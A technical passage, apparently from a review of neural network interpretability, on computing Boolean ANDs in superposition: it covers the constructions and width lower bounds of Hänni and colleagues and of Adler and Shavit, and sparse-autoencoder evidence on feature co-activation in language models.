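Hänni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by drawing a new code for each correction layer. The circuit and input determine in advance which gates are active in every layer. Unlike in a trained network, the new connections are therefore independent of the active gates, however correlated those gates are.

### Later constructions and trained networks

*Circuits in Superposition* (2024), a post from Apollo Research, replaces the Boolean gates with small neural networks. It concludes that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. Like the AND constructions, this one requires sparsity, which here means that only a few of the small networks may be active on any one input.

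The error calculation for several layers was wrong. A commenter on the original post found the same noise for one layer but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), by Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq, confirms the mistake and changes the construction to control the errors. An editor's note on the original post says that the post's main conclusions remain largely intact.

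The corrected calculation also restricts how the small networks share neurons. In a discussion of a follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, its author explains that no two small networks may share more than one neuron, and that the error estimates depend on this. Any k active small networks therefore share at most k neurons with an inactive one, so this condition on pairs limits the overlap for every input, as a bound on coherence does. It also limits how many neurons each small network can use. The follow-up spreads the signal that a small network is active over six pairs of neurons, and its author could not use more pairs without breaking the rule.

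Another post, *Ping pong computation in superposition*, presents a construction that one reader describes as noise-free and based on a different principle. If it is noise-free, it would not need the assumption that errors have random signs.

Trained networks may have quite different weights from these constructions. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies dense circuits for the pairwise-AND task, observes that the earlier constructions generally rely on sparse weights to protect neurons from irrelevant inputs. The random normal network of Hänni and colleagues is an exception, since all its weights are nonzero.

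Shi and colleagues also review three studies of whether training produces this kind of computation. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which seemed to show computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the task also contained an unintended linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

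Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the clean task with different losses. With squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest. With losses that raise errors to a higher power, from 2.5 to 8, and so penalise large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features, much like the random connections in the AND network.

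Dropping half the features can be a good solution on average, but it violates any small uniform tolerance. The fourth-power network also fails a strict tolerance, because the slope of its outputs is only about 0.81 times the correct value.

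## Exact computation and a lower bound that tolerates errors: Adler and Shavit

The deep construction of Hänni and colleagues needs about m^(2/3) neurons per layer and passes small errors from one layer to the next. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reduce the width to about the square root of the number of outputs and restore exact Boolean values after every layer. They also prove that, at fixed depth and precision, no network can be much narrower, even if it gives wrong answers on a sizeable share of inputs.

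### One network for every list of ANDs

The input has m Boolean features, and the task is to compute an ordered list of m′ ANDs, each of two different features. Swapping two outputs gives a different task. The network receives the features as d activations and must return the m′ results as d activations, with d smaller than m′. One architecture must handle every list, and only its parameters may change between lists. Adler and Shavit also study a simpler task, in which the outputs are the m input features in a new order.

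These conditions explain why the lower bound doesn't contradict the one-layer network of Hänni and colleagues, which makes all pairwise ANDs readable with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier version of this network beats their bound. The network's weights are the same whichever ANDs a user wants. The user selects them with read-off vectors, one for each AND, which are outside the layer. In the extreme case of reordering, the layer can leave its activations unchanged if the designer may pick new read-off vectors for each order. Adler and Shavit count all the information that distinguishes one task from another, including any stored in the read-offs.

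### Counting parameter settings

A network with B bits of parameters has 2^B possible settings, and each setting computes one function, so the network needs at least as many settings as there are tasks to cover. A fixed set of m′ pairs can be ordered in m′! ways, each a different task, so B must be at least log₂(m′!), which is of order m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, this bound is 18.5 million bits. If the pairs can also be chosen freely from a million features, the bound rises by 20.4 million bits.

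A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of d² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order √(m′ log m′), so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d ANDs. Two matrices of width 4,096 with 16-bit weights hold 537 million bits, enough to distinguish the orderings of at most 23 million ANDs. For comparison, a layer of that width can store about 6 × 10²⁷ features that can be read linearly when at most two are active.

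The argument makes no assumption about activation functions, feature directions or superposition, but it doesn't give a bound for any particular list. A regular list, such as features 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on, has a very short description. Most lists have no such pattern, and fewer than one task in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the bound.

### What wrong answers save

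To allow for errors, Adler and Shavit fix the m′ pairs and use one test input for each, with only that pair of features active. The correct output then contains a single 1, whose position gives that AND's place in the order. Correct answers on all the test inputs would reveal the whole order. A network that errs on a fraction δ of them reveals the order with at most δm′ mistakes.

Adler and Shavit treat this as an error-correction problem. They select a collection of orders, any two of which differ on more than 2δm′ test inputs, so the network's answers can be within δm′ mistakes of at most one order in the collection. To build the collection, they pick an order, discard every order too similar to it, and repeat. Each pick removes at most m′!/((1 − 2δ)m′)! orders, so the collection has at least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! members. For any fixed δ below 1/2, the parameters must still hold on the order of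 m′ log m′ bits.

A more direct count gives a slightly stronger result. The answers from one parameter setting are close enough to at most m′!/((1 − δ)m′)! orders, so the network needs at least ((1 − δ)m′)! settings. This count also works when δ is above 1/2. For a million ANDs, the two bounds are:

| Test inputs answered wrongly | Bits, by error correction | Bits, by direct count | Minimum width, relative to no errors |
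|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 million | 18.5 million | 100% |
| 1% | 18.1 million | 18.3 million | 99% |
| 10% | 14.5 million | 16.5 million | 94% |
| 25% | 8.7 million | 13.6 million | 86% |
| 50% | no bound | 8.7 million | 69% |
| 90% | no bound | 1.5 million | 29% |

The last column uses the direct count. Allowing errors reduces the number of bits so little because the required bits are spread evenly over the test inputs. Each correct answer identifies one position in a million, which takes nearly 20 bits, so allowing 1% of the answers to be wrong reduces the total by about 1%. In linear reading, by contrast, a decoder that may fail on a few rare sets of features avoids the k² requirement.

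Random choices inside the network don't help either. If the network answers each input correctly more than half the time, running it repeatedly and taking the most common answer recovers the same information.

The error rate depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. A million features form 500 billion pairs, and a list of a million ANDs contains only one in 500,000 of them. A network that always outputs zeros is correct on all the other pairs and needs no parameters. An error rate of one in 100,000 on uniformly random pairs is therefore no evidence that a network computes anything. The all-zero network would still fail the standard that Hänni and colleagues set, because its error rate falls only as 2/m when m′ = m, which is too slow to count as negligible.

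The bound also depends on whether the outputs must be in a fixed order. If a network only has to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order, Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound of order m′ log(m(m − 1)/(2m′)) bits when no errors are allowed. If errors are allowed on less than an eighth of the test inputs, the bound is of order m′, provided the list contains at most half of all pairs. When the list contains every pair, there is only one unordered task, so counting gives no bound.

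### Routing features to shared neurons

The corresponding construction has width of order √m′ log m′, a factor of √(log m′) above the lower bound. The abstract of the February 2026 version gives the width as √(m′ log m′), but the proofs and the abstract's count of m′ log² m′ parameters both imply the larger width.

The reordering task shows the basic step. Each feature writes a 1 to a random set of r neurons, with r of order log m. Its read-off averages those neurons, which gives at least 1 if the feature is active and usually a small fraction if it is absent. A threshold at 1/2 would recover every feature, but applying it to each read-off would take m neurons. The designer instead multiplies three matrices in advance to get a single d × d matrix. The first reads the features, the second reorders them, and the third encodes them again. Each neuron then receives its correct value plus some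 interference, and the network applies the threshold to the d neurons.

With one active feature, this interference averages about mr²/d² per neuron. For a million features and r = 20, the average stays below 1/4 only if the width exceeds 40,000, and the width must be larger still because interference varies randomly between neurons. The network then removes the interference in two ReLU steps. It computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), which turns every value below 1/4 into exactly 0 and every value above 3/4 into exactly 1.

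To compute an AND, the designer picks a random set of about log m′ neurons for that output and connects both input features to all of them. With a bias of −1, those neurons turn on only if both features are active. The next matrix averages each set and writes the result in a new code. The published algorithm relies on a single ReLU to remove the interference at this point, but when a neuron has one active feature, a bias of exactly −1 lets positive interference through. Shifting the two-step threshold up by 1 fixes this.

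This routing works as long as each feature is in few ANDs. A feature in m′^(1/4) ANDs connects to about m′^(1/4) log m′ neurons, and two such features share about log m′ neurons by chance. With more connections, these chance overlaps would overwhelm the real signals. Adler and Shavit therefore treat features differently according to how many outputs they affect. For a million ANDs, the thresholds are about 32 and 1,000 outputs.

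At most about 63,000 features can appear in more than 32 ANDs, because a million ANDs have only two million input slots. As in the one-layer network of Hänni and colleagues, each of these features gets its own random set of neurons, and the network reads the AND of two such features from the neurons they share. If one of these features is paired with a feature that appears in few ANDs, the designer connects the less-used feature to a random subset of the other's neurons.

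Common features, those in more than 1,000 ANDs, need one more mechanism. When two of them are active, they turn on a constant fraction of the neurons in the part of the network that pairs common features with rare ones. A neuron detects this case and sends a large negative signal that sets all of that part's outputs to zero. Zero is correct because only two features are active, so no rare feature can be on. Another part of the network computes the AND of the two common features.

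### Exactness for two active features, and the cost of more

Only the construction is random. The designer can test the finished network on every pair of features and draw new random connections if any test fails. This gives a worst-case guarantee for k = 2, with exact outputs on every permitted input. Each layer outputs exact zeros and ones, so the designer can check the layers one by one and chain any number of them without accumulating errors.

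For k = 2, however, two active features can make at most one AND true, so a second layer of ANDs always outputs zeros. Deep circuits are interesting only when k ≥ 3, and the circuit must then keep its later layers sparse, because k active features can make up to k(k − 1)/2 ANDs true.

The detector fails when a third feature is active. If two common features and one rare one are active together, it wrongly silences the ANDs that involve the rare feature. Adler and Shavit fix this by making paired copies of the network and assigning each feature at random to one copy in each pair, so that any two active features end up together in at least one copy without the other active features. Detectors silence the copies with too many active features, and the network combines the remaining results.

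This multiplies the width by a factor of order k · 2^k · log m. For k = 3, a million features and a million ANDs, the formulas give about 9.5 million neurons, ignoring constants, which is far more than one neuron per AND. The width of Hänni and colleagues' deep construction grows only as k². For a million features, the exact construction is narrower than theirs only up to k = 5, ignoring logarithms and constants. The lower bound uses inputs with two active features and doesn't grow with k, so it doesn't show whether the exponential growth is necessary. Adler and Shavit note that most of the other parts of the construction work for any constant k, so the problem comes mainly from features that appear in very many ANDs.

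Some limit on k is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer with far fewer than m′/log m′ neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture if it handled every input. The conjecture is a standard assumption in computer science about how quickly any algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a long list.

### Why d² and d^(3/2) can both hold

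For constant k and ignoring logarithmic factors, the deep construction of Hänni and colleagues handles about d^(3/2) features per layer, while the exact construction handles about d². For 4,096 neurons, these expressions come to about 262,000 and 16.8 million. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) attribute the difference to what each construction maintains between layers, in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the retitled later version of their paper on linear read-offs.

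Hänni and colleagues keep every read-off within about 1/√d of its true value. Their correction layer can correct errors of that size only when m is below about d^(3/2). Adler and Shavit allow larger read-off errors and require only that a threshold gives the right answer. Borobia and colleagues stress that d^(3/2) is what one template can be shown to achieve, not a limit on other networks.

The difference depends on the number of neurons per feature as well as on rounding, since the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues also rounds its neurons. Suppose each feature writes +1 or −1 to r random neurons and one feature is active. The read-offs of absent features then have a root-mean-square error of 1/√d, whatever r is. When r is small, this error comes from a few read-offs with large errors while the rest have none, and increasing r spreads it into small errors across many read-offs.

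When the network rewrites the features in a fresh code, each neuron adds up about mr/d read-offs. Their errors have random signs and total about √(mr)/d, which is small as long as m is well below d²/r. In the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, r is about √d, which gives the limit of d^(3/2). With r of order log m, the limit is close to d², but a single collision changes a read-off by 1/log m instead of 1/√d. A threshold can tolerate that error, but it is too large if all read-off errors must shrink as 1/√d. This estimate covers only the rewriting step, but it shows how requiring small linear errors can reduce capacity.

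### ANDs that natural inputs rarely use

The counting bound depends only on the ANDs that inputs make true. If natural inputs make only 10,000 of the million ANDs true, the network can output zero for the rest. Assigning 10,000 ANDs to a million output positions takes about 200,000 bits, so the minimum width falls to about a tenth of its previous value. The worst-case bound for linear reading fell much less, by 19%, when 99% of the features could appear only in fixed patterns.

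With unequal frequencies, allowing errors also reduces the minimum width more. Suppose the frequency of an AND is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in text. The 237,000 most common ANDs then account for 90% of all occurrences. A network that may be wrong on 10% of occurrences need not compute the remaining ANDs, which reduces the bound to at most 4.7 million bits and the minimum width by about half. With equal frequencies, the same error rate reduced the width by only 6%.

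Correlation between ANDs has a weaker effect. If the million ANDs form 500,000 pairs whose members are always true together, swapping the two outputs of a pair changes nothing, so the network doesn't need to store their order. This saves one bit per pair, or less than 3% of the total. For groups of 20, the saving is about 17%.

A trained language model computes a single function rather than a whole family of them, so the bound applies to what its architecture could learn. Adler and Shavit suggest extending it by training one architecture on different random shuffles of a text with r words. If sufficiently different shuffles always led to sufficiently different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They don't attempt to prove this, and natural text has far more structure than shuffled words.

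### Routing in small trained networks

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for the same routing in networks trained by gradient descent. In their main example, a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output learned to compute whether at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND.

Among the hidden neurons that push the output towards "true", the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights on the same six neurons, which had negative biases, as the construction requires. The network also used a mechanism that the construction lacks. In neurons that push the output towards "false", the weights of paired inputs tended to have opposite signs, so the inputs cancelled when both were active and pushed the output towards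 "false" when only one was.

To recover the formula from this pattern, Adler and colleagues matched each input with the other input whose weights had the most similar absolute values. This found nearly all the pairs when the network had enough training data to generalize well.

The example shows routing but doesn't test the capacity bound, because each of the eight ANDs could have had its own neuron and, with only one output, the results were not in superposition. Adler and colleagues suggest that the network may have shared neurons anyway because there are many more solutions with shared neurons than without.

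A second experiment increased the number of clauses until training failed. The formulas combined ANDs of four variables each, chosen from 32 inputs, and the networks had 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. In each case, errors began when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. This does not rule out quadratic capacity, because the number of inputs stayed fixed. The number of weights therefore grew only in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, and a limit set by the number of parameters would also be roughly linear. With 16 hidden neurons, the network has 545 parameters, and specifying 16 such clauses takes about 200 bits.

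## Which features are active together in language models

The capacity theorems depend on up to three assumptions about active sets: that they are limited in size, resemble independent or uniform random draws, and are unrelated to the feature directions. Researchers can test these assumptions on language models only indirectly, because they first have to estimate the features.

### A statistic for each assumption

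A convenient measure of how much the number of active features varies between tokens is its variance divided by its mean. The ratio is 0 if exactly k features are active on every token. If features are independent and feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, the variance is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is slightly less than the mean, Σ pᵢ, so the ratio is just below 1. A ratio well above 1 means the number varies far more than it would if the features were independent.

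For a pair of features, the lift compares how often both are active with how often they would be if they were independent:

lift(i, j) = P(i and j both active) / (pᵢpⱼ).

Independent features have a lift of 1, and features that exclude each other have a lift of 0. The two statistics are connected, because the variance of the active count includes the covariance of every pair. If all features are rare and k are active on average, then

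variance / mean ≈ 1 + k(L − 1),

where L is the average lift, with each pair weighted by pᵢpⱼ. With k = 30, an average lift of 1.1 raises the ratio from 1 to 4 and doubles the standard deviation of the active count, from 5.5 to 11. A dependence too weak to notice in any single pair can therefore make the count vary widely.

The remaining assumption is that which features are active together is unrelated to their directions. To test this, a researcher can compute the interference on active sets from real text, then shuffle the features among tokens and compute it again. The shuffle keeps each feature's frequency but removes its tendency to be active with particular other features. If the assumption holds, the typical interference should be about the same in both cases.

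### What a sparse autoencoder measures

Researchers usually estimate features with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation vector from a few learned directions. Its encoder computes a value for each latent, or candidate feature, and sets most of these values to zero. Researchers then run text through the model and record which latents are active on each token.

This evidence is indirect, partly because the autoencoder's training method affects how many latents are active. A TopK autoencoder keeps exactly k latents active on every token, so the variance-to-mean ratio of its active count is 0 regardless of the language model. By the formula above, its average lift must be about 1 − 1/k, so any pairs that co-occur more often than chance must be offset by pairs that co-occur less often than chance. Other autoencoders penalize active latents during training, and the strength of the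 penalty affects the average active count.

Choosing the wrong number of active latents also changes what the latents represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an autoencoder with too few active latents mixes correlated features into one direction, because this improves its reconstruction. Too many active latents also lead to mixed features. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few. When features are mixed, two that often occur together may appear as a single latent, which hides their co-activity. One feature can also split into several latents, which may then look like separate features that occur together or exclude each other.

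A good score on standard evaluations does not rule out these problems. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

### The number of active features

Early studies tested only whether activations were sparse. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, broke activations down into weighted sums of learned directions. In synthetic data, counting the nonzero weights overestimated the true number of features. One of their alternatives divides the sum of the weights by the largest weight, so ten equally strong features count as 10, but one feature of strength 1 and forty of strength 0.1 count as 5. They mostly used a variant that adds a penalty for the part of the activation that the weighted sum fails to reconstruct.

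On synthetic data, both measures followed the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. Deng and colleagues applied them to the token embeddings of several small language models and every layer of four small BERT models. The embeddings were much sparser than Gaussian noise, and the BERT activations were sparsest in the first and last layers. These results support sparsity as a general description but do little to establish a limit on k, because the measures are averages and become insensitive at higher counts.

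Later autoencoders let the number of active latents vary from token to token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) kept the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n tokens, which fixes the average per token at k. They trained these autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed activations better than TopK autoencoders, which suggests that some tokens need more latents than others. The number on individual tokens ranged from one to more than 80.

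That range rules out a fixed count, but it does not show a long tail. Bussmann and colleagues used averages of 16, 32 and 64 active features per token and don't state which one this range comes from. If features were independent, more than 80 would be active on about 2% of tokens at an average of 64, and practically never at an average of 32. The lowest counts come from the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information. If one token in 128 is such a marker, these markers add between a quarter and a half to the variance-to-mean ratio at averages of 32 and 64. A useful measurement would exclude them and report the variance, which the paper does not give.

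The number of active features may also grow as a text goes on. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary at a given position. This dimension rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed almost constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. The paper uses intrinsic dimension to approximate the number of concepts in the activations, but it isn't a count of active features.

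If the number of active features grows over the course of a text, mixing early and late tokens makes the count more variable. Suppose the early half of tokens has 20 active features on average and the late half has 40, with independent features within each half. The variance-to-mean ratio over all tokens is then 4.3. If every feature is twice as frequent in the late half, every pair of features also has a lift of 1.11, solely because both features become more frequent later in the text.

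An average of 30 active features would then be a poor guide to interference. For the random code with a million features in 4,096 neurons, the bound on the chance that at least one feature is misread rises from 8 in a million with 20 active features to 4% with 30, and with 40 it guarantees nothing. A capacity estimate should therefore use a high percentile of the active count. The evidence so far gives no reliable figure for that percentile, but it does count against setting k close to the average.

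### What a hard limit would imply

A strict upper limit on how many features are active at once has consequences that researchers can test without counting the active features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most k feature directions with positive weights. They also assume the lower bound of the restricted isometry property at level 2k, which is enough to ensure that different k-sparse inputs have different activation vectors.

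Suppose also that every set of k features occurs, with sufficiently varied values. Peng and colleagues prove that the features are then essentially unique. Any other well-behaved code that describes all the activations exactly with fewer directions must use at least 2k of them on some input. The proof links each true direction to the directions that reconstruct it in the competing code. If that code always uses fewer than 2k directions, every group of true directions is linked to at least as many competing ones. By Hall's theorem, a standard result on matching, each true direction can then be matched to a different competing direction, so the competing code cannot have fewer directions.

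A worst-case guarantee covers the same combinations as the condition that every set of k features occurs, but natural features violate this condition. For example, a text about jazz is also about music, so "jazz" never occurs without "music". For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that the inputs that activate each feature are still unique, although the directions no longer are.

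Real autoencoders have too few latents and reconstruct activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues assume that exactly k features are active on every input and that, when any feature i is active, any other feature j is absent with at least some fixed probability ρ. If ρ = 0.05, j could still be active 95% of the time that i is, so the theorem requires much less than independence. Under these assumptions, an autoencoder of a given size should recover the most common features, and larger ones should recover the same features plus rarer ones.

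The tests used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Of the directions found with 4,096 latents, 72.6% in the first model and 69.4% in the second had a close match in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, gave a median of 1% and at most 15%.

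The theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear in medium-sized autoencoders and come back in larger ones. A medium-sized autoencoder may use one latent for "starts with ab" and another for "starts with ap", with the general feature "starts with a" mixed into both, so no latent is active on all words that start with a. A larger autoencoder has room for the general feature as well. Peng and colleagues found this pattern, but it went away when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents as the largest ones.

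These results are good evidence for stable, reusable directions but much weaker evidence for a hard limit on how many features are active at once. Peng and colleagues chose the active count themselves, between 32 and 128, and their simulations recovered features even when this choice was somewhat wrong. The theorem also predicts much less overlap than they found. If a feature's frequency were inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered would be proportional to the square root of the autoencoder's size, or about 64 for 4,096 latents if the unknown constant is 1. The experiment found nearly 3,000 persistent directions. A weaker assumption than a hard limit might predict the same pattern.

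A more direct test would be to train large autoencoders with increasing values of k. With a hard limit, the reconstruction error should stop falling once k reaches that limit, whereas with a long tail it should keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts. But the autoencoder would need a latent for nearly every feature, since features missing from its dictionary also cause errors, and no one knows how many features there are.

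### Pairs that occur together

Uniformly random active sets give every feature the same frequency, but autoencoder latents differ widely in frequency. In an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and 41 active on average, equal frequencies would mean that each latent is active on 0.25% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens, over 40 times that rate. Features with unequal frequencies can still be independent, so a test of independence has to account for these differences.

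Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often each pair of autoencoder latents was active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They compared this rate with the product of the two latents' individual frequencies, which is the rate expected if the latents were independent. Many pairs co-occurred much less often than expected, and some more often. In GPT-2 Small, the average number of active latents levelled off at about 30 per token as the autoencoders grew from 768 to 49,152 latents.

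Some of the pairs reflect how latents divide up meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent responded to "some of" and another to "all of", and both were active on "many of". Other pairs responded to different senses of an ambiguous word such as "how". In these cases, the language model may have two features active at once, or it may have one graded feature that the autoencoder approximates with two latents.

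Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and that only a small fraction form clusters. Their clustering method supports a weaker claim, because it can isolate latents that are not independent. It scores each pair by the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is, and then discards weak links until no cluster has more than 200 latents. Suppose two latents are each active on one token in 1,000, and are active together 100 times as often as they would be if independent. They would score only about 0.05, so the method could discard their link.

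They also found less co-occurrence in larger autoencoders. Part of this decline is arithmetic. Thirty active latents form 435 pairs regardless of the autoencoder's size, but doubling the number of latents roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, so the average rate per pair falls even if the lift doesn't change. The sample of about two million tokens is also small for the largest autoencoder, where a typical pair should be active together on fewer than one token. If the two latents were independent, they would have no tokens in common almost half the time, so a count of zero is weak evidence of whether they are independent. For the smallest autoencoder, even ten active latents per token would give a typical pair about 350 expected joint tokens, so the departures from independence there are much more reliable.

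Co-occurrence among latents also depends partly on how the autoencoder is trained. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a penalty on latents that a second autoencoder can break down into simpler parts. In autoencoders trained on the same language model, GPT-2 Large, this penalty reduced co-occurrence and increased reconstruction error by 9.3%, while the average number of active latents stayed at 64.

Hierarchies are the clearest exception to independence. In the largest autoencoder for gemini-embedding-2, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent behaved as a special case of another, such as "Potatoes" and "Food", or "John Coltrane" and "Jazz". These are only one in 75,000 possible pairs, so a random sample of pairs would contain hardly any, but there is nearly one such pair per latent. If "Jazz" is active on one text in 500, and is active whenever "John Coltrane" is, that pair has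 a lift of 500.

Active sets also depend on earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that activations at the previous 500 positions could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. Even 500 unrelated vectors would account for about a quarter of the variance in a space of 2,000 equally important dimensions, and they plot a baseline for comparison. The dependence doesn't change the average failure rate of a random-input guarantee, but failures may occur at consecutive tokens, because a harmful combination of features can persist through a passage.

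Features are therefore not independent, and using a larger autoencoder doesn't remove some of the dependence. It is still uncertain how far typical pairs are from independent, because the studies that measured co-occurrence on single tokens used small models and had too few tokens to measure rare pairs.

### Co-activity and feature directions

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' directions and the similarity of their activity can vary independently, even if the sparse autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly. Any relation between the two similarities in a trained model is therefore an empirical fact about that model and its autoencoder.

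*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares latents from two autoencoders trained on GPT-2, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. For pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.5, the similarity of the directions accounted for 87% of the variation in the similarity of their activity. But many of these pairs are probably the same feature found twice. The 87% figure also excludes the large numbers of much smaller overlaps that cause most of the interference in a wide layer.

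The relation also appears at the scale of topics. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by co-occurrence and, separately, by direction. Agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than when they randomly reassigned the labels of the direction groups. A classifier also predicted a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Latents for mathematics and computer code, for example, formed a group by both co-occurrence and direction.

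Those figures show that the relation is not due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. The blocks are also too long to show which features interfere, because features interfere only when they are active on the same token. With 41 active latents per token, an average latent would appear in nearly half of all blocks if it were active independently on each token. Two latents can therefore share many blocks without ever being active on the same token.

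Together, these studies suggest that co-activity is probably related to geometry, but they don't establish whether the relation increases interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that in a toy model trained on word counts, overlaps between correlated features can even reinforce the signal.

Comparing interference on real and shuffled active sets would address this question directly, but no published study appears to have done so. The comparison would begin with a table of which latents are active on which tokens. The simplest shuffle would reorder each latent's column independently, which preserves the latent's frequency but changes how many latents are active on each token. A second shuffle would preserve both by repeatedly finding two tokens and two latents where each token has only one of the two latents active, and a different one, then swapping those latents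 between the tokens. The difference in interference between the two shuffles would show the effect of how the active count varies across tokens, and the difference between the second shuffle and the real data would show the effect of which latents occur together.

The result should include the rate of misread features as well as the average interference, because harmful combinations may be rare. In the code of 100 triangles, suppose "Christmas", "December" and "snow" share a triangle, each is active on 2% of tokens, and all three are active together on 1%. The code fails on at least that 1%. After the simple shuffle, the three coincide on only 8 tokens in a million. A random-input theorem that used the correct frequencies but assumed independence would therefore underestimate their contribution to the failure rate by a factor of 1,250. A lower rate on real sets than on shuffled ones would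 suggest that training had separated the directions of features that often occur together.

Using an autoencoder for this test creates two problems. Its encoder was trained to read latents accurately on real active sets, so it might do worse on shuffled ones even if the language model's own directions interfere no more on shuffled sets than on real ones. Also, if interference makes an absent latent look active, the table records it as active, and the test then treats that error as correct.

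Synthetic data could show how serious these problems are. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides an artificial model with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at a time. The model draws correlated normal variables, one for each feature, and activates a feature when its variable exceeds a threshold. The thresholds set how often each feature is active and the correlations set the co-occurrence, so a researcher can change one and keep the other fixed. For two features that are each active on one sample in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 between their normal variables gives a lift of about 2.8.

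The model can also include feature hierarchies and features that exclude each other. Its correlations are assumed, so it cannot show how features behave in real text. But the true interference is known, so a researcher could check whether an autoencoder trained on the synthetic activations gives the right answer before using the same test on a language model.

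## How structured inputs and trained directions change the bounds

Features in language models are not independent, and training sets their directions in response to the combinations that occur. Either fact can raise or lower interference, depending mainly on whether the effects of features that are active together add up or cancel in a given read-off.

### Pairs that push the same way

Fix one feature i and write gⱼ for its overlap vᵢ · vⱼ with feature j. The interference I on feature i is the sum of gⱼ over the other active features. Squaring this sum gives one term for each active feature and one for each ordered pair of them, so its average over inputs, the second moment, is

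E[I²] = Σ pⱼgⱼ² + Σ pⱼₗgⱼgₗ.

Here pⱼ is the probability that feature j is active, pⱼₗ is the probability that j and l are both active, and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Borobia and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for the error summed over all features, and it holds for every distribution of active sets.

If the features were independent, with the same frequencies, pⱼₗ would equal pⱼpₗ. Co-activity therefore changes the second moment by

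Σ (pⱼₗ − pⱼpₗ)gⱼgₗ.

The change is positive if most pairs of features that occur together more often than chance have overlaps of the same sign with feature i, and negative if most have overlaps of opposite signs. Opposite overlaps then cancel more often than they would if the features were independent.

Suppose k = 50 features are active in a layer of d = 4,096 neurons, and each overlaps feature i by +1/64 or −1/64, the typical size for random directions. Let c be the average product of the signs over pairs of active features, so c is 1 if all the signs agree and 0 if they agree as often as they differ. The second moment of the interference is then (k/d)(1 + (k − 1)c). Even a small c matters because it is multiplied by k − 1. If 51% of the active pairs agree and 49% differ, c is 0.02 and the second moment nearly doubles.

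The table compares three patterns, in which each independent sign is equally likely to be positive or negative on any input.

| Signs of the 50 overlaps | Typical interference | Chance that it reaches +1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.11 | 3 in a million |
| Five groups of ten, with one sign per group | 0.35 | 1 in 32 |
| One common sign | 0.78 | 1 in 2 |

From the first row to the second, the typical interference triples, but the error rate rises about 11,000-fold. When features come in groups of g that share a sign, the tail bound weakens from exp(−d/(8k)) to exp(−d/(8kg)), so the required width grows from order k log m to order kg log m. With a million features and k = 50, groups of ten raise the required width from about 5,500 neurons to 55,000. When a single group contains all k active features, a guarantee for random inputs needs a width of order k² log m, the same order as a worst-case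 guarantee with random directions.

A constant shift in the read-off does no harm, because a network can correct it with the feature's bias. If all 50 overlaps were positive on every input, the read-off would always be 0.78 too high, and a threshold of 1.28 would correct this exactly. Only the part of the interference that varies between inputs requires extra width.

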